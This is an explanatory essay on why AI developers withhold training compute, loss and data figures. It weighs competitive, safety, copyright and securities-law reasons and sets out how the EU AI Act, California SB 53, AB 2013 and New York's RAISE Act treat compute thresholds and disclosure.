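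Compute is also harder to count when a developer trains the same base model repeatedly. Nesov infers from the loss plots that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and later added 4 × 10²⁵, each stage would be below 10²⁶ but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. The meaning of Anthropic's limit depends on whether it covers only the latest stage or all of the model's training.

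## Why most figures stay private, and what the law requires

IT之家 reports that when Anthropic announced that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, McCandlish acknowledged that developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. Developers cite competition most often, but safety, copyright suits, securities law and a lack of demand for disclosure also play a part. Some of these reasons apply to compute, some to loss and some only to training data.

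### What a competitor could learn

A plot of loss against compute shows how efficient a developer's training method is. Suppose two developers measure loss on the same text. One publishes a loss of 0.76 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other finds from its own scaling curve that it would need 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The second developer now knows that a method four times as efficient exists. It also knows roughly what finding that method is worth, because at $2 per H100-hour and a utilisation of 0.4, its own run would cost about $280 million and its competitor's $70 million.

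A high benchmark score can come from pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from letting the model reason for longer, so a competitor can't tell from the score which of them to work on.

Publishing a loss trend without compute figures reveals less than publishing both. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's test takes about 13 times the effective compute. OpenAI could have used 13 times as much compute with the same method, or the same compute with a method 13 times as efficient. A competitor would need to know which to decide between buying chips and doing research.

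| Published figure | What a competitor can work out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How capable the finished model is | Which stage of training produced the ability |
| Compute total alone | Roughly what the run cost | How good the base model is |
| Loss trend on a private text | How fast the base models are improving | Whether more compute or better methods caused it |
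| Loss against compute on a shared text | How efficient the method is, and whether a larger run would pay | How the method works |

Competitors have used such figures before, as DeepMind did with GPT-3's size and token count and Meta did with the Chinchilla results.

A small company can benefit from publishing the same plot. Magic wrote that it doesn't have 100,000 chips and so has to compete on efficiency. It put the cost of matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss at about $0.5 million and the cost of its largest run at about $4 million, and calculated from its scaling laws that an equally capable model would otherwise cost more than $100 million. Competitors learned that a large efficiency gain was possible but not how to achieve it, and investors learned that Magic might have achieved it.

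Competition doesn't explain why developers keep old figures private. Nearly four years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI has published the model's loss but not its training compute. The compute total would let a competitor add a FLOP scale to the 2023 loss plot, which describes methods that OpenAI used in 2022. Meta has since documented a larger run in detail. Developers could publish compute totals two or three years late with little commercial harm, but few do.

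### Safety arguments on both sides

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report partly by arguing that details of the speed-up would help others go faster. In the same post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he also gave the main argument for disclosure, which is that most AI research happens inside the leading companies, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge how quickly progress is accelerating. He added that this rate determines how quickly the risks grow.

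Well-informed outsiders misjudged how much progress had sped up at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated about two times. Including the unreleased models rules out the view that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump at Mythos, which someone could still argue from the released models alone.

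One loss figure can be enough for a useful calculation. 凤凰网 reports a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026, and Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at about 0.70 or below. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, the recent rate that Cotra and Denain calculated with their METR colleague, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. That rate may not last, but nobody outside OpenAI could make the estimate until the company published its figures.

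Publishing compute totals creates a safety risk even when the totals reveal nothing about methods. In a LessWrong thread started by backslashN, the commenter 2001zhaozhao concluded from Anthropic's statement that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that better training methods are easier to find. Both, if true, would make a secret project easier. A government might not try if it believed it needed 10²⁷ FLOP, but 10²⁶ FLOP costs only about $140 million on rented H100s.

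Keeping the totals secret also creates a safety risk. Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development, would make advances in training methods public because governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to use them. That is safe only if the people who set the size limit for monitoring know how much compute a dangerous model takes, and developers have kept that number to themselves. The safety case for withholding the totals is weak, because good planning needs only the totals and a secret project would still need the methods. Developers could also give the totals to governments without publishing them.

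Secrecy also makes developers' promises hard to check. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when the run starts. An evaluator with access to the training records could confirm both dates.

### Copyright suits and training data

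Authors have used published training details to support lawsuits against developers. The GPT-3 paper gave token counts for two book collections, Books1 and Books2, but did not list their titles. In their June 2023 complaint against OpenAI, the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad used the published sizes to estimate that the collections held about 63,000 and 294,000 books, and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many. Meta had named the source of LLaMA's books, a part of the Pile called Books3. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors cited this disclosure when they sued Meta in July 2023.

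In November 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about why it had deleted the GPT-3 collections.

The case against Anthropic shows how much a copyright lawsuit can cost. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training on books was fair use and did not need the authors' permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, or $360 million to $72 billion for that many books.

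Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer's liability depends on how it obtained its copies, and a list of sources is evidence of how it did so. Information revealed in one case can also lead to another. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion, relying partly on what the authors' lawsuit had revealed about the company's downloads.

Copyright is therefore a strong reason to withhold the names and sizes of data sources, but a poor reason to withhold the total number of training tokens, because a total of 15 trillion doesn't show where any of them came from. Copyright has no bearing on compute or loss. It also can't fully explain the secrecy about GPT-4's data, since OpenAI declined to describe that data three months before Tremblay and Awad sued.

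### Securities law and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company that does this in the United States must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of an important fact, or omitted one that the law required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

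Before Anthropic published its loss trend, thezvi argued that this law might be holding the company back. If Anthropic already had the numbers, an investor could ask why the registration statement left them out, and could then challenge every choice behind them, such as which test text was used. thezvi expected Anthropic to wait until 14 December, the end of its "quiet period", during which a newly listed company limits what it says in public.

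SEC review gives companies another reason for caution. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer compared the seven published drafts of Anthropic's filing and inferred that SEC staff had made the company remove boasts and qualify its figures. In the final version, for example, Anthropic warns that run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a year) is neither an accounting measure nor a forecast. A training loss figure would need at least as much explanation, because few investors know what it measures.

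The legal risk is probably small for figures like Anthropic's. Omitting a fact supports a claim only if the law required its disclosure or its absence made the rest misleading. Damages under Section 11 depend on a fall in the share price, and Anthropic's loss trend was good news for shareholders. A company whose loss had stopped falling would face more risk from publishing it. Companies can also include details about training in a registration statement. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its own that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month.

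Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Kaplan published the loss trend on 4 December, ten days before the quiet period ended. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained* describes the restrictions as tightest before the public filing and looser afterwards. In the 25 days after listing, the main duty is to give buyers the prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors.

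Securities law doesn't explain why Anthropic published no figures between 2023 and its listing, when it was private, though it might have delayed the company's figures by a few weeks. Microsoft, whose shares have traded since 1986, published its own model's loss within days of OpenAI's essay.

### Nobody asks, and the losses don't compare

Developers publish benchmark scores because customers use them to choose a model. Kaplan pointed out that customers don't pay for a low loss, and the same is true of training compute. Publishing loss or compute figures takes staff time and legal review but brings in no sales.

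AI21's record suggests that some figures stay private partly because few people ask for them. The company gave Stanford's transparency researchers the size and compute of Jurassic-2 when they asked, fourteen months after the launch, but disclosed no compute for its next model. A company with a strong commercial reason for secrecy would not have answered the researchers. IBM and Writer, the exceptions in the 2025 index, may have disclosed their compute because their business customers' purchasing departments are more likely to ask.

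Developers can also object that publishing their losses would mislead readers who compare companies. PYMNTS attributes this objection to Microsoft's Suleyman, and the Hindustan Times also raises it. It is a good reason not to rank companies by loss but a poor reason for secrecy, because a competitor that can't compare its own models' losses with OpenAI's learns little from OpenAI's numbers. A developer that relies on this objection therefore has a weaker claim that publishing would help its rivals.

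### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to compute figures for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, but does not require developers to publish the figures. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Cohere's Tiny Aya, at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would just qualify.

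The Act adds duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply supporting evidence. It can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, based on their size, data, benchmark results or number of users. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so the public can see which models are listed, but not how much compute they took.

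Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers the model's parameter count, training time, compute and energy use, and the type and origin of its data. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation and must protect any trade secrets in it. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version, with the parameter count but not the compute. Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold do not have to prepare either version.

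Under the guidelines, developers can estimate compute from the chips or from the model's design. They can use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. Outside estimates are much rougher, and the one for Cohere's Command R+ spans a sevenfold range.

The total must include the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, so later stages that used only 4 percent as much compute would take the model past it. Further training by the same developer counts towards the same model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing one model's training into several runs.

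Secrecy causes a practical problem for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, a figure it often cannot find out. In that case, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. If the original model has systemic risk and took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the company faces a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁵.

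The public gets a summary of the training data. In the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, describe licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the web domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10 percent. They give amounts only as broad ranges, as Cohere did in its form for Command A+.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025, such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. This delay does not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few days after the cut-off.

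The Act's lists of required information do not include loss. The Commission can request additional information needed to assess compliance, which could include loss, but developers have no duty to measure loss on any particular text.

### Rules in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to share their safety test results. The reports went to the government, not the public. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

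The 10²⁶ figure remains in state law, as 凤凰网 notes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications. A developer of such a model whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Companies can redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

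SB 53 does not require developers to state a model's compute to anyone. A reader can infer at most that a model's training compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and only if its developer identifies it as a frontier model under the law. Many developers also publish safety reports for smaller models, so a report alone does not show that a model passed that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test, and gives large developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to report a compute total either.

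Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data, covering the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives the compute figure | Who receives information on data | Loss |
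|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission, with the notification above 10²⁵ and on request below it | The public, in summary; regulators in more detail | Not required |
| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ | No exact total required; the government learned which models were above the threshold | No one | Not required |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No one | No one | Not required |
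| California AB 2013 | None | No one | The public, in summary | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | No one | No one | Not required |

### Capable models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's statement means some of the most capable models of 2026 fall outside the definition in SB 53. The law still applies to a company that has trained even one model above the threshold, so Anthropic must publish a risk framework if, for example, Mythos passed 10²⁶ operations. But the duty to report on each new model and most of the duty to report incidents cover only frontier models as the law defines them. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

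Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's figure. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds. He still considers the lower threshold reasonable, but also wants rules to take account of what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

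Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Epoch AI earlier estimated, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. At the later estimate of sixfold a year, it will take about fifteen months. Magic says it has matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on private code with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the lower threshold of 10²⁵. However, the resulting model did much worse on mathematics after a short reinforcement learning stage.

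Fixed compute thresholds still help regulators find the developers with the largest budgets, because a company knows its compute before a run starts and regulators can check it against chip records. But they are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, called perplexity a better basis than compute for limits on development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A legal limit on perplexity or loss would need a common test text that no developer trains on, and no regulator has one.

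California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Federal law could also override the state thresholds. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would replace significant parts of state AI law with national rules.
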